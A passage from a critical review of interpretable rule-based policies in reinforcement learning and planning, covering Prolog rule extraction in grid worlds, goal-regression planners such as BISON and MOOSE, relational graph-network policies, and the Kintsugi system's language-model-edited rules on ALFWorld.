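Garrido-Merchán also tried replacing the random search for edits with a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Claude received three of the rule lists learned from teachers stopped early, with returns of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.344. It identified an extra condition about the door in the rule for walking to the key. Because of that condition, an agent beside the door without the key had no useful rule to follow. Claude wrote a version of the rule without the condition for each list, and added a rule for picking up the key to the third.

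All four edits passed the exact test, and each list reached the best possible return. The random search had reached the same returns after evaluating 65, 98 and 57 candidates.

The experiment shows that a language model can find a fault by reading the rules, and that the test doesn't depend on who proposed the edit. But the random search takes less than a second in KeyDoor, so saving evaluations has no practical value there. Saving them would matter if each evaluation were slow, but exact returns are usually unavailable in environments large enough to make evaluation slow. Claude also worked in an interactive session, so others can recheck its four edits but can't reproduce how it arrived at them.

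### One list of rules on three grid sizes

For the transfer test, Garrido-Merchán used DoorKey, a similar task from the MiniGrid collection. The agent turns and moves forward through two rooms, fetches a key, unlocks the door and walks to the goal. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 teachers on 8 × 8 grids and extracted several students from each. All of them then played on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids without further training.

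The students included rules, CART trees and VIPER trees. One version of each tree used the same relational features as the rules, such as whether the agent is facing the key. The other used the row and column of the agent and each object. PPO doesn't estimate the return of each action, so this version of VIPER weighted states by how much more likely the teacher was to take its top action than its second. The table gives average returns, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

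| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

Every policy transferred except the trees that used coordinates. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" may identify the room with the goal on one grid and the room with the key on a larger one. These trees had much lower returns than the others even on 8 × 8, although a caption in the paper describes them as matching there. They were also far larger, with medians of 359 and 387 leaves, compared with 17 and 14 for the relational trees. The Prolog program had nine rules.

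Returns on different grid sizes are not directly comparable. Farama's *Door Key*, the official description of the task, gives the reward for success as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). MiniGrid's usual limit for this task is ten times the square of the grid's width, or 640 steps on 8 × 8 and 2,560 on 16 × 16. If Garrido-Merchán kept these limits, a return of 0.95 means about 36 steps on the smaller grid and 142 on the larger one.

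The formula also makes differences on the large grid look small. The rules succeeded in every episode on that grid, so their return of 0.988 corresponds to about 34 steps. The teacher's return of 0.978 could mean that it also always succeeded but took about 63 steps, or that it was as fast as the rules but failed in one of every hundred episodes.

### What the teacher could see

The neural teacher transferred about as well as the rules, so a policy doesn't need logic to work on a new grid size. The network probably transferred because its input in MiniGrid is normally only the 7 × 7 cells in front of the agent, whatever the size of the grid, so a door directly ahead looks the same on a 6 × 6 grid as on a 16 × 16 one.

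The teacher's 12,038 parameters are consistent with a design that reads the agent's view rather than the whole grid. This is exactly the number in a pair of networks that each have two layers of 32 units, receive 147 numbers describing the view and four for the agent's direction, and choose among the five actions DoorKey uses. Other designs could have the same total, but a network that read the whole grid would normally need a different number of inputs for each grid size, a problem that *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) had to address when moving networks between grids.

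Variety in training probably helped too. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) notes that the sizes of the two rooms change from episode to episode, even on an 8 × 8 grid. The neural network that failed on larger grids in the NLRL experiments was trained without this variety.

The comparison between students also supports the conclusion that transfer depended on the choice of features. Relational trees transferred as well as rules, while coordinate trees failed, even though the same two algorithms produced both kinds of tree. First-order logic did make the program shorter, because a rule with a variable for the action can replace several branches of a tree.

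DoorKey also doesn't test whether the rules can handle more objects, since it always has one key, one door and one goal. Replacing particular objects with variables is supposed to let rules do this, as in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026).

### The search inside a predicate

One of the DoorKey programs amounts to this:

```
A          :- nav(goal, A).
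pickup     :- facing_key.
toggle     :- facing_door, carrying_key.
toggle     :- facing_door.
A          :- nav(key, A).
A          :- nav(door, A).
turn_right :- not facing_clear.
toggle.
```

Most of the program's work is finding routes, which it does with `nav`, a predicate that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand as a breadth-first search. The search explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it finds the object. It returns the next action on a shortest path around the walls and the locked door. Because this search works on any grid, route-finding on larger grids did not have to be learned, and the rules only choose the next destination.

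The search may also have had more information than the teacher. On a 16 × 16 grid, the key is often outside the 7 × 7 view, so an agent with only that view has to look for it. The rules averaged about 34 steps, roughly the length of a shortest route including turns. This suggests `nav` searched the whole map, and the relational trees had the same help.

A fairer test of relational features would leave out the search and give the trees only the offsets from the agent to each object. If those trees also transferred to new grid sizes, that would show that relative positions are enough for transfer.

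Reading the program also reveals a fault. The fourth rule opens the door whether or not the agent has the key, which makes the third rule redundant. If the agent faces the locked door before it has the key, the action changes nothing, so the agent repeats it until time runs out. The average return of 0.950 on 8 × 8 is low enough that a few episodes could have ended this way. Adding `carrying_key` to the fourth rule would fix the fault, which resembles the one Claude found in KeyDoor.

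### Lower fidelity, equal transfer

On new states from 8 × 8 grids, the rules matched the teacher 90.7% of the time and the relational trees about 98.7%, yet the rules transferred as well as the trees. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the right measure for this task is whether the structure is independent of grid size, not fidelity on the training grid.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. Many disagreements probably lower fidelity without affecting the return. If the key is three cells ahead and two to the left, the agent can go forward first or turn first, and both routes may take equally long. The search always picks one of them, and the teacher may take the other.

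The experiment does not fully support the second half. The trees had high fidelity and also transferred, so the results show only that a student can transfer without the last few percentage points of agreement with the teacher. Fidelity on 16 × 16 grids would be more relevant to transfer, because it would show whether the student still acts like the teacher there.

Measuring agreement separately for each action would also help. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract rules from records of an agent's behaviour and measure how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. In DoorKey, a mismatch on picking up the key could make the agent fail the episode, while one on turning left or right would often be harmless.

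### Control tasks without objects

Garrido-Merchán also applied the method to three standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link arm. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft. The observations are lists of physical quantities such as angles and speeds, so there are no objects for variables to refer to. The conditions are thresholds, such as "the angular velocity is at least 0.148".

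The number of intervals per feature controls how detailed the rules can be. With two intervals, each feature has one threshold at its median. These tasks have too many states to list, so Garrido-Merchán collected training data with DAgger and estimated returns from sample episodes.

| Task | Features | Neural teacher | Rules, 2 intervals | Rules, 12 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 490 | 210 (9 rules) | 480 (about 120 rules) |
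| Acrobot | 6 | −84.3 | −87.2 (12 rules) | −84.7 (about 85 rules) |
| LunarLander | 8 | 221 | −201 (20 rules) | 155 (about 300 rules) |

Acrobot is the clearest success. A dozen rules nearly matched the network, and a person can read them as a strategy for swinging the arm. In CartPole, a list of nine rules chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time but earned less than half the network's return, because small errors accumulate until the pole falls. About 34 rules were enough to reach a return of 473, but a list that long is much harder to follow.

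LunarLander shows most clearly why agreement with the teacher can mislead. When the rules were learned only from states the teacher had visited, finer thresholds steadily raised agreement, but the lander still crashed and the return stayed between −467 and −240. The teacher never enters the dangerous positions that a slightly worse policy does, so its flights contain no examples of how to recover. DAgger added those positions, and the return rose to 155. Agreement still levelled off near 78%, and the rules never matched the teacher.

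### Rules against decision trees

Garrido-Merchán compared the rules with CART and VIPER trees on CartPole and Acrobot, averaging the rules' returns over all the interval settings. The trees scored higher with all 15 teachers on both tasks. They led by 76 to 79 points on CartPole and 14 to 15 on Acrobot. Garrido-Merchán lists the Acrobot result as a match, but it is a loss for the rules. The ordered rules scored about 60 points higher on each task than another method, in which unordered rules vote on the action.

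The average overstates the trees' lead on CartPole, where the maximum score is 500. At the finest setting the rules scored 480, so a tree could beat them by at most about 20 points. Most of the average gap comes from coarse rule lists that were easier to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* found that VIPER trees with up to eight levels also scored 480 on CartPole. VIPER's original perfect score was on an easier version of the task with only 200 steps.

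The limit of three added conditions per rule may explain the remaining gap better than the form of the rules does, since a leaf eight levels down a tree can depend on eight conditions. Garrido-Merchán attributes the gap to the form, arguing that an ordered list can't share conditions between rules as a tree shares its branches. But any tree can become a list with one rule per leaf, which would be long and repetitive but would choose the same actions.

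The choice of thresholds might also explain the rules' whole deficit on Acrobot. Using thresholds that a tree would choose raised their return there by 19 points, which is more than the deficit, but lowered it on CartPole by 48. Garrido-Merchán concludes that thresholds don't explain the deficit, but bases this on the average of the two tasks.

There was no comparison with trees on LunarLander. The study that tested VIPER on CartPole also tested trees with up to eight levels on LunarLander, where they averaged −169 with VIPER and −150 with a method close to plain DAgger. Those trees were small and the teachers were different, but the task is evidently hard for trees too.

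### Why more features can require many more rules

A threshold on one feature gives a boundary parallel to an axis, so rules built from such thresholds can only approximate a diagonal boundary with steps. Suppose the correct action depends on which of two features is larger, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dividing each feature into 10 equal intervals gives 100 square cells, and the diagonal cuts 10 of them in half. Whichever action is assigned to those cells, it is wrong in half of each, or 5% of the total area. Doubling the number of intervals halves the error to 2.5%.

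Garrido-Merchán proves that this holds more generally. With B intervals per feature, the lowest possible disagreement rate shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so rules can imitate a network as closely as desired. But with d features, a slanted boundary can pass through about $B^{d-1}$ cells. With 12 intervals per feature, that is 1,728 cells for CartPole's four features and about 36 million for LunarLander's eight.

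These are worst-case cell counts, and one rule can cover many cells. If the boundary depends on only two of the eight features, rules can ignore the other six and need only about B steps. The measured lists had far fewer rules than there were cells, with about 300 rules for LunarLander. Acrobot also needed fewer rules than CartPole despite having two more features, so the number of features can't be the only reason LunarLander was so hard to imitate. A soft landing requires precise control, whereas an Acrobot agent that applies the wrong torque can usually correct it on the next swing.

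## Rules and relational networks on planning problems of any size

In DoorKey, the rules, the relational trees and the neural teacher all worked on grid sizes they had not trained on, but tests on a few sizes can't show that a policy works on every size. In classical planning, one can sometimes prove that it does. A classical planning problem consists of objects, the facts true at the start, the facts that make up the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which add some facts and delete others.

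*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* presents BISON, which learns rules for such problems from demonstrations and uses a neural network to control a robot arm's movements. The same four researchers had already built MOOSE, which learns rules in much the same way from plans that a planning program computes. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes MOOSE.

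### Working backward from the goal

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. The robot walks to the backyard, picks up the cake, walks back and puts it down.

Goal regression starts from the goal and works out what had to be true before each action. If g is the set of facts needed after action a, the facts needed before it are

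$$\text{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \text{add}(a)) \cup \text{pre}(a)$$

Here add(a) contains the facts the action adds and pre(a) its preconditions. The formula applies only if the action deletes nothing in g.

| Action, starting with the last | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|
| Put down the cake in the kitchen | robot in kitchen, holding cake |
| Walk from backyard to kitchen | robot in backyard, holding cake |
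| Pick up the cake in the backyard | robot in backyard, cake in backyard, hand free |
| Walk from kitchen to backyard | robot in kitchen, cake in backyard, hand free |

The dog never appears, because no action in the plan depends on it. The next step, lifting, replaces each object with a variable:

```
1  put_down(X, L) :- robot_at(L), holding(X), goal_at(X, L).
2  move(M, L)     :- robot_at(M), holding(X), goal_at(X, L).
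3  pick_up(X, M)  :- robot_at(M), at(X, M), hand_free, goal_at(X, L).
4  move(L, M)     :- robot_at(L), at(X, M), hand_free, goal_at(X, L).
```

The atom `goal_at(X, L)` is true only while X still has to get to L. The number before each rule is how many actions remain until that goal, and the agent uses the applicable rule with the lowest number.

Lifting also keeps coincidences from the demonstration. The robot happened to start in the room where the cake belonged, so rule 4 uses `L` for both places. If the robot must take a book from the backyard to the attic after delivering the cake, no rule applies, because it is in the kitchen rather than the attic. A second demonstration with a different starting room would give `move(K, M)`, with a separate variable for the robot's position. With that version of rule 4, the four rules can deliver any number of items.

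### A proof for any number of objects

The BISON theorem applies to problems with C-bounded goal independence. Goal independence means that an agent can achieve the facts in the goal one at a time, in any order, without undoing the others. The bound C limits the size of the solution for each fact. For any set of predicates and actions and any C, the theorem guarantees that some finite set of demonstrations is enough for the method to learn rules that solve every such problem.

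The proof counts the possible subproblems. A solution with at most C actions can mention only a limited number of objects, so there are finitely many different solutions once we ignore the objects' names. If the demonstrations cover all of them, the agent has a rule for every situation it can meet on the way to a single fact. It can then achieve the facts one after another, however many there are. The number of rules is at most

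$$|P| \cdot M^M \sum_{k=0}^{C} \big(|A| \, (kN + M)^N\big)^k$$

with |P| predicates, |A| types of action, and at most M arguments per predicate and N per action. For the delivery problem, with four predicates, three actions, at most two arguments each and C = 4, this comes to about 130 billion. Four rules are enough, so the bound is no guide to how many demonstrations a person should collect. The theorem doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular set is sufficient either.

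The bound C also excludes most route-finding. In the delivery problem, `move` takes the robot from any room to any other in one action. If the robot had to walk through every room on the way, larger buildings would need longer solutions, and no finite C would cover all buildings. The theorem therefore covers plans that are long because there are many goals, but not because a single goal is far away. Chen and colleagues removed route-finding from three of their twelve test domains and left problems of this kind to future work. In DoorKey, a hand-written search found the route.

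### Goals that interfere with each other

The Sussman anomaly, a classic problem from 1973, violates goal independence with only three blocks. C stands on A, and B stands on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

If the agent first works on getting A onto B, it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it first works on getting B onto C, it needs only one move, but A is then under both other blocks. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, so the agent has to prepare for one goal before completing the other.

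Rules learned by regression can loop forever on this problem. The agent is one move away from having B on C, so it makes that move. To reach A, it then takes B off and puts it on the table. This restores the starting position, so it puts B back on C.

Chen and colleagues tested how common such conflicts are in 38 domains from planning competitions. They put each problem's goals in a random order and achieved them one at a time by the shortest route. This produced a result within the time and memory limits for 1,184 problems, and the result was a valid plan for 590 of them. All 58 results were valid in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, but none of the 35 results were valid in the standard block-stacking domain.

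Finding an order of the goals that works can be very hard, so it is not enough that one exists. Chen and colleagues prove that when this is the only guarantee, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, even if each goal is easy to solve alone. For example, when visiting every town on a map exactly once, each step is trivial but a wrong order leads to a dead end.

Goal independence is sufficient for success but not necessary. In Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, only 41% of the results in the goal-order test were valid. MOOSE still solved every Barman test problem in all five training runs, although it trained on problems with at most 27 objects and the test problems had up to 853. Across its eight classical and four numeric domains, it failed only in Logistics, where two of the runs missed one problem each.

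### From facts to arm movements

BISON's demonstrations are recordings of a simulated robot arm. A labelling function, which people supply, turns the positions of the arm and objects into atoms such as `holding(block1)`. Whenever the atoms change, BISON searches for the symbolic action that explains the change. Regression and lifting then take milliseconds.

A neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters learns to carry out each symbolic action by imitating the recordings. Its input includes the chosen action and the objects involved in it, but no other objects. Having ten blocks in a scene instead of three therefore makes little difference to the network, as long as the other blocks aren't in the way.

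The tests used four tasks, each in two versions:

- In Blocks, the arm moves each block to the target of the same colour.
- In Factory, a new block appears whenever the arm places one of the original blocks.
- In Colour, a platform gives each block a random colour, and the arm then puts the block on the matching tray.
- In Gacha, a box dispenses blocks of random colours until the arm has one for each tray.

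The systems trained on 200 demonstrations per task, each with three objects, and the tests used one to ten objects. The table shows how often BISON succeeded.

| Task | Finished blocks stay put | Finished blocks may teleport away |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 99% | 95% |
| Factory | 97% | 62% |
| Colour | 54% | 99% |
| Gacha | 65% | 64% |

In Colour, the success rate nearly doubled with teleporting blocks, even though they should make the task harder. The symbolic rules are the same in both versions, so the difference probably comes from the arm's network, which had to be trained separately for each. The researchers also attribute most failures to that network, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

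Two neural networks without rules did worse than BISON overall, and their performance often dropped with more than six objects. One of them received the symbolic facts as well as the positions, but succeeded in only 33% of episodes in the easier version of Blocks. SmolVLA, a pretrained model that controls robots from images and text, completed no tasks, although it had to work from images while the others received processed object data. Planning programs that made a new plan after each unexpected result came closest to BISON's performance, but they couldn't handle Gacha, where the blocks don't exist when planning starts.

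Without the arm, BISON's rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, whereas LAMA, a leading planner, struggled with a few hundred. LAMA has to search for a plan, while the rules only have to find the next applicable action.

These comparisons do not show that networks need rules to handle more objects, because the neural agents had to choose the next subtask and control the arm with a single network, while BISON separated these two tasks. A better test would have a network choose only the symbolic actions.

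### Relational networks on larger problems

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained networks of that kind in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, although not in BISON's tasks. Their graph neural networks represent each object by a list of 64 numbers. For every true fact, such as "A is on B", a small network combines the numbers for A and B and sends a message back to each. After 30 rounds of messages, the full network scores every state the agent could reach with one action. All objects share the same weights, so the network can run on any number of them.

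The networks learned from reward alone on small problems. The table shows the share of larger test problems they solved when they always chose the highest-scoring state they had not yet visited. The first version learned from one sampled next state at a time, and the second considered all possible next states.

| Domain | Training | Test | One next state | All next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
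| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall (visit cells) | up to 3 × 3 | up to 10 × 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 2–8 floors | up to 59 floors | 97% | 100% |
| Delivery | smaller grids | larger grids | 96% | 100% |
| Gripper (carry balls) | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 80% | 100% |
| Reward (collect items) | up to 10 wide | 15–25 wide | 40% | 80% |
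| Spanner (tighten nuts) | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 82% | 68% |
| Grid (keys and doors) | smaller problems | larger problems | 71% | 79% |
| Logistics | smaller problems | larger problems | 77% | 36% |

Written rules are not necessary for transfer to larger problems. The block-stacking results are especially impressive because goals in that domain interfere with each other, so the BISON theorem does not cover it.

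The network solved 77% of the Logistics problems, but mostly by wandering through new states until it found the goal. On the 15 solved problems with a known shortest plan, it took 23,839 steps in total, compared with 308 for the shortest plans. When the agent chose each step at random according to the network's probabilities, and so could revisit states, it solved only 14%.

Researchers can also prove what such networks can represent. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) uses goal regression to build a network directly from the definitions of the actions. For a single goal fact in Blocks, Logistics and several other domains, the network needs to track only a fixed number of objects at once. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is an exception.

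In most of these domains, however, the number of layers has to grow with the problem, because information travels only one link per layer. Mao and colleagues tested this in a simplified Logistics domain after training on problems with up to 10 cities. A three-layer network solved every 10-city problem but only 23% of those with 50 cities. A network with more layers for problems with more cities solved all of them. The same limit explains the failures in Reward, where the next item could be more than 30 steps away.

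Training may not find a suitable network even when one provably exists. Ståhlberg and colleagues see no logical obstacle in the Spanner domain, but their networks failed on problems with more nuts or spanners than in training. The agent can't go back for a spanner it has left behind, and training apparently included too few of these dead ends. More accurate estimates of each state's value during training raised the success rate to 100%.

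### What two variables cannot express

In Logistics and Grid, the obstacle is that graph networks of this kind can compute only features expressible in C2, which is first-order logic with two variables and counting. A C2 formula can state that at least 17 objects each have at least 5 neighbours. It can also describe a long chain of relations by reusing its two variables, but after each reuse it can no longer refer to the object that the variable previously stood for.

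In Logistics, an agent needs to know whether a package on a plane is already in its destination city. Following the links from the package to the plane, the airport and the city uses up both variables. At that point, a C2 formula can ask whether some package has its destination in this city, but no longer whether it is the package the chain started from. A first-order rule has no such difficulty, because it can simply repeat a variable:

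```
unload(P, V) :- in(P, V), at(V, L), in_city(L, C), in_city(D, C), goal_at(P, D).
```

Suppose two packages are on different planes in different cities, and each package is in its destination city. If the two destinations are swapped, every object still has the same kinds of neighbours, however far one follows the links. If everything else is symmetrical too, the network must give both states the same value, although only the state after the swap requires another flight.

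*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already found this pattern. Its networks learned optimal policies in domains where C2 features were enough, but not in those that needed three variables.

One remedy is to supply the missing relation as an additional fact, as *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) did for several domains. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added a fact for "this package is in the right city", the share of Logistics problems solved rose to 91%, with plans about 4.5 times as long as necessary. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so they then trained the network to reach the goal without going in circles instead. With both changes, it solved every problem, and its plans were 11% longer than necessary. They expect the same changes to work in Grid but have not shown it.

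*Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) instead tries to make the networks more expressive, so a person would not need to diagnose which relation is missing.

*Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (2025) argues that these networks cannot learn some features that C2 can express. One example is whether a goal is unachieved, such as a block that should be on another but isn't, which takes only two variables to express. In the network described above, "A is on B" and "A should be on B" produce separate messages. The numbers for A can record that it is on a block and should be on a block, but not always whether these are the same block. The networks still solved every Blocks problem, perhaps because blocks in a real tower usually differ enough in position to tell them apart.

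### What rules add, and the vocabulary they need

BISON learned just two rules for Blocks:

```
1  place(X, L) :- holding(X), clear(L), goal_at(X, L).
2  pick(X)     :- clear(X), gripper_free, goal_at(X, L).
```

Reading the rules reveals a case they don't cover. Suppose the red block is on the blue target and the blue block is on the red one. The arm picks up the red block, but the blue block occupies the red target, so rule 1 doesn't apply. Rule 2 doesn't apply either, because the gripper is full. The arm is stuck, although it could put the red block on a spare spot and continue. The demonstrations evidently never included this case. The test problems may not have either, and if so, the success rates would not reveal it.

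A person could fix this by adding a rule for putting a block aside and another that gives priority to blocks whose targets are free. They could then check by hand that the new rules don't loop. With a graph network, they would have to suspect the problem first, add training examples, and test whether the behaviour had changed. Hara and Watanabe showed that proofs about trained networks are possible for relations in family trees and graphs, but nobody has produced one for the policies in this section.

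Both approaches need people to supply a vocabulary. The graph networks received the same kind of facts that the rules use, along with a list of the states each action could lead to. When a relation was missing in Logistics, a person had to add it.

*Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019) introduced the First-Order State AutoEncoder, an early attempt to learn the vocabulary itself, without labels. The network receives objects that another system has already separated, describes them using only true-or-false relations, and must reconstruct them from that description. To do this well, it has to find informative relations.

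In a sliding-tile puzzle, one learned predicate was true when two tiles were in a particular row and the first was to the left of the second. Another, which is harder to name, was true when the first tile was in one corner and the second was anywhere in the middle row. A planner using the learned facts solved all 40 puzzle problems and all 30 problems with photorealistic images of three blocks.

However, Asai gave the planner a list of every possible transition instead of action rules with variables. Three blocks have 2,592 transitions and five have 518,400, and preparing the five-block list took more than 128 GB of memory. Although the predicates had variables, the plans could not transfer to problems with more blocks.

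*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* cites many later systems that learn predicates and action definitions from sensor data, and attributes much of the recent progress to vision-language models. BISON, however, is given its predicates and action definitions, along with a labelling function that it assumes is correct. If that function labels an occupied target as clear, the arm will follow rule 1 and put one block on top of another. The theorem about the rules does not rule out this error.

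## Kintsugi: rules repaired by a language model and run without it

BISON's rules got stuck when two blocks occupied each other's targets, and a person who noticed this could fix it with another rule. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make this kind of repair. The model reads records of failed runs and proposes small edits to a set of rules, and an edit takes effect only if it passes several tests. The method uses no gradients, and the finished rules run without the language model. In BlendRL, by contrast, GPT-4o wrote the rules once from a task description.

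### The knowledge base and the program that runs it

The main test is ALFWorld, a set of text games that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built from a simulator of household robots. A typical task is to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent reads sentences about what is in front of it and replies with commands such as "open cabinet 1".

Kintsugi keeps what it knows about the task in a structured file, the knowledge base. Each entry has a type that determines what it must contain:

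- Predicates test the current state. For example, `holds_target` is true if the agent is carrying the object the task asks for.
- Object facts record, for instance, that a cabinet can open and a microwave heats things.
- Operators list what an action requires and what it changes.
- Policy rules choose the next action.
- Recovery rules respond to failed actions.
- Goal templates divide a task into steps, such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it away.

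A deterministic program runs the file. At each step it updates the predicates, checks the policy rules in order of priority, and takes the action from the first rule whose conditions are all true, much as in Garrido-Merchán's Prolog lists. It also records which entries it used, so a person can trace any action to a particular rule.

### Repairing the closed-cabinet failure

Suppose the agent has carried a cup to the right cabinet, but the cabinet is closed. The agent tries to put the cup inside, nothing happens, and it keeps trying until it runs out of steps.

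Between runs, the language model reads a record of the failure, including which predicates were true and which rule chose each action. The agent found the cup and the cabinet without trouble, so the fault must lie in the rules for putting things down. The model proposes a new one:

```
OpenGoalRecep
if:    task_uses_deposit, ready_to_deposit,
       at_goal_recep, current_openable_closed
then:  OPEN
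```

The edit must specify the operation (here, adding a rule), its place in the file, its content and its expected effect. A type check, which uses no playing time, rejects the edit if a field is missing or the rule uses a predicate that doesn't exist.

The agent then plays games with closed containers, where the new rule should help. It also plays games with open containers and with surfaces that don't open, to check that it can still solve them. A cruder rule, such as always opening containers, might fix the cabinet problem but make the agent waste steps or issue invalid commands elsewhere.

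If K is the current knowledge base and K′ the edited one, Kintsugi accepts an edit that passes the type check if

$$M_{\text{protect}}(K') \ge M_{\text{protect}}(K)$$

and either

$$M_{\text{focus}}(K') > M_{\text{focus}}(K)$$

or

$$M_{\text{focus}}(K') = M_{\text{focus}}(K) \ \text{ and } \ H_{\text{focus}}(K') > H_{\text{focus}}(K).$$

$M_{\text{focus}}$ is the success rate on the games the edit should fix, and $M_{\text{protect}}$ is the success rate on the games it must not break. $H_{\text{focus}}$ is a measure chosen in advance, such as how rarely the agent attempts invalid actions. It lets Kintsugi accept an edit that is useful but not yet enough to win a game.

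The rule compares averages, so an edit could break one protected game if it fixed another. This can't happen when the agent already solves every protected game, as it did in ALFWorld. The tests also cover only the games in the two sets, whereas Garrido-Merchán could accept edits based on the exact return over all of KeyDoor.

### Scores on three text benchmarks

Cao and colleagues evaluated Kintsugi on the 134 games in ALFWorld's "valid-unseen" split, with a limit of 50 steps per game. GPT-5.5 proposed edits to a knowledge base that started with no policy rules. Adding eight rules for finding objects and putting them away raised the number of solved games from 0 to 41. Two rules for examining objects under a lamp raised it to 59, and three for cleaning, heating and cooling raised it to 134.

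The other two benchmarks were WebShop, where the agent buys a product that matches a description, and TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes. The table shows success rates. The last row is for the agent in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combines GPT-4o with examples of past successes and Python checks that block impossible actions.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
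|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 39.5% | 21% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, knowledge base in the prompt | 50% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, knowledge base as tools | 97.8% | 36% | 97% |
| Kintsugi | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | 94.8% | 51% | 94% |

In the middle two rows, GPT-4o applies the same knowledge that Kintsugi uses. With the whole file in its prompt, it often chose a reasonable action at the wrong time. When it could look up individual entries as it played, it did almost as well on ALFWorld and TextCraft as the program that runs the rules directly.

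The first row makes the language model look weaker than it is. Wen and colleagues got 76.9% on ALFWorld from the same version of GPT-4o by having it write out its reasoning between actions. Against that score, Kintsugi's lead over the model alone would fall from about 60 points to 23. GPT-4o is also old, and a newer model might need less help.

On WebShop, Kintsugi leads Wen and colleagues' agent by only one point over 100 shopping sessions. Product listings often omit the detail needed to identify the right item, and no rule can supply it. Lookup tools also helped less than the prompt on WebShop, perhaps because they made it harder for GPT-4o to compare products side by side.

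### What "unseen" means

Shridhar and colleagues set the unseen games in rooms that don't appear in the training games, with different furniture and layouts. The six task types and the sentence patterns for the goals stay the same. The unseen games may also use very few new rooms, since *ALFRED* (2019), the dataset behind ALFWorld, has 108 rooms for training but only four in its unseen validation split.

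Kintsugi's rules were evidently edited using these same test games. The three rounds of edits targeted 41, 18 and 75 games, which add up to 134 and match the number of games of each type in the test set. Cao and colleagues state that in another run, where GPT-4o proposed the edits, every check used all 134 test games. The score of 100% therefore shows that a short list of rules can solve these games, but it doesn't measure performance in new rooms. The comparison with Wen and colleagues is also unfair, because their agent learned from 50 training tasks outside the test set.

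The rules might still work in new rooms, since a rule like `OpenGoalRecep` doesn't mention any particular cabinet. But a much simpler script, from Chen and Chen's *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), already works in new rooms. It searches the most likely places first, based on where objects were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence of steps. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps. A perfect score on ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence of a sophisticated policy.

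The standard games also hardly test recovery from failure. When Chen and Chen made attempts to handle objects fail 30% of the time, their script's success rate fell to 33.6%. The rate returned to 100% when the script repeated any command that got the reply "Nothing happens". Kintsugi's recovery rules are meant for such problems, but Cao and colleagues didn't test them this way.

### Which parts of the knowledge base matter

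Cao and colleagues removed one part of the finished knowledge base at a time and replayed 120 ALFWorld games:

| Part removed | Games solved |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Predicates | 0 |
| Object facts | 0 |
| Policy rules | 0 |
| Goal templates | 40 |
| Operators | 120 |
| Recovery rules | 120 |

Operators and recovery rules made no difference in ordinary play. The policy rules evidently contain enough conditions to choose actions without the operators. The only evidence for the recovery rules is a single test in which the agent needed them to handle an invalid command. In a smaller test, removing the facts about where objects usually are had no effect, so 50 steps leave plenty of time to search.

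Much of the agent's ability comes from what people supplied. The game uses a fixed sentence to report that a cabinet is closed, so grounding `current_openable_closed` is easy compared with recognising a closed cabinet in an image. Heating an object takes one command. The agent also receives a list of the commands currently possible, which includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there. A version of Chen and Chen's script that read only this list also solved every unseen game.

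The run with GPT-4o as editor shows how much the program contributes. GPT-4o failed to build a working knowledge base until Cao and colleagues described the high-level plans the program could carry out. It then made ten edits, and the score stayed at zero until the tenth raised it to 134. The final file had no separately learned policy rules, because the program could turn general plans into actions by itself.

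### Robot arms

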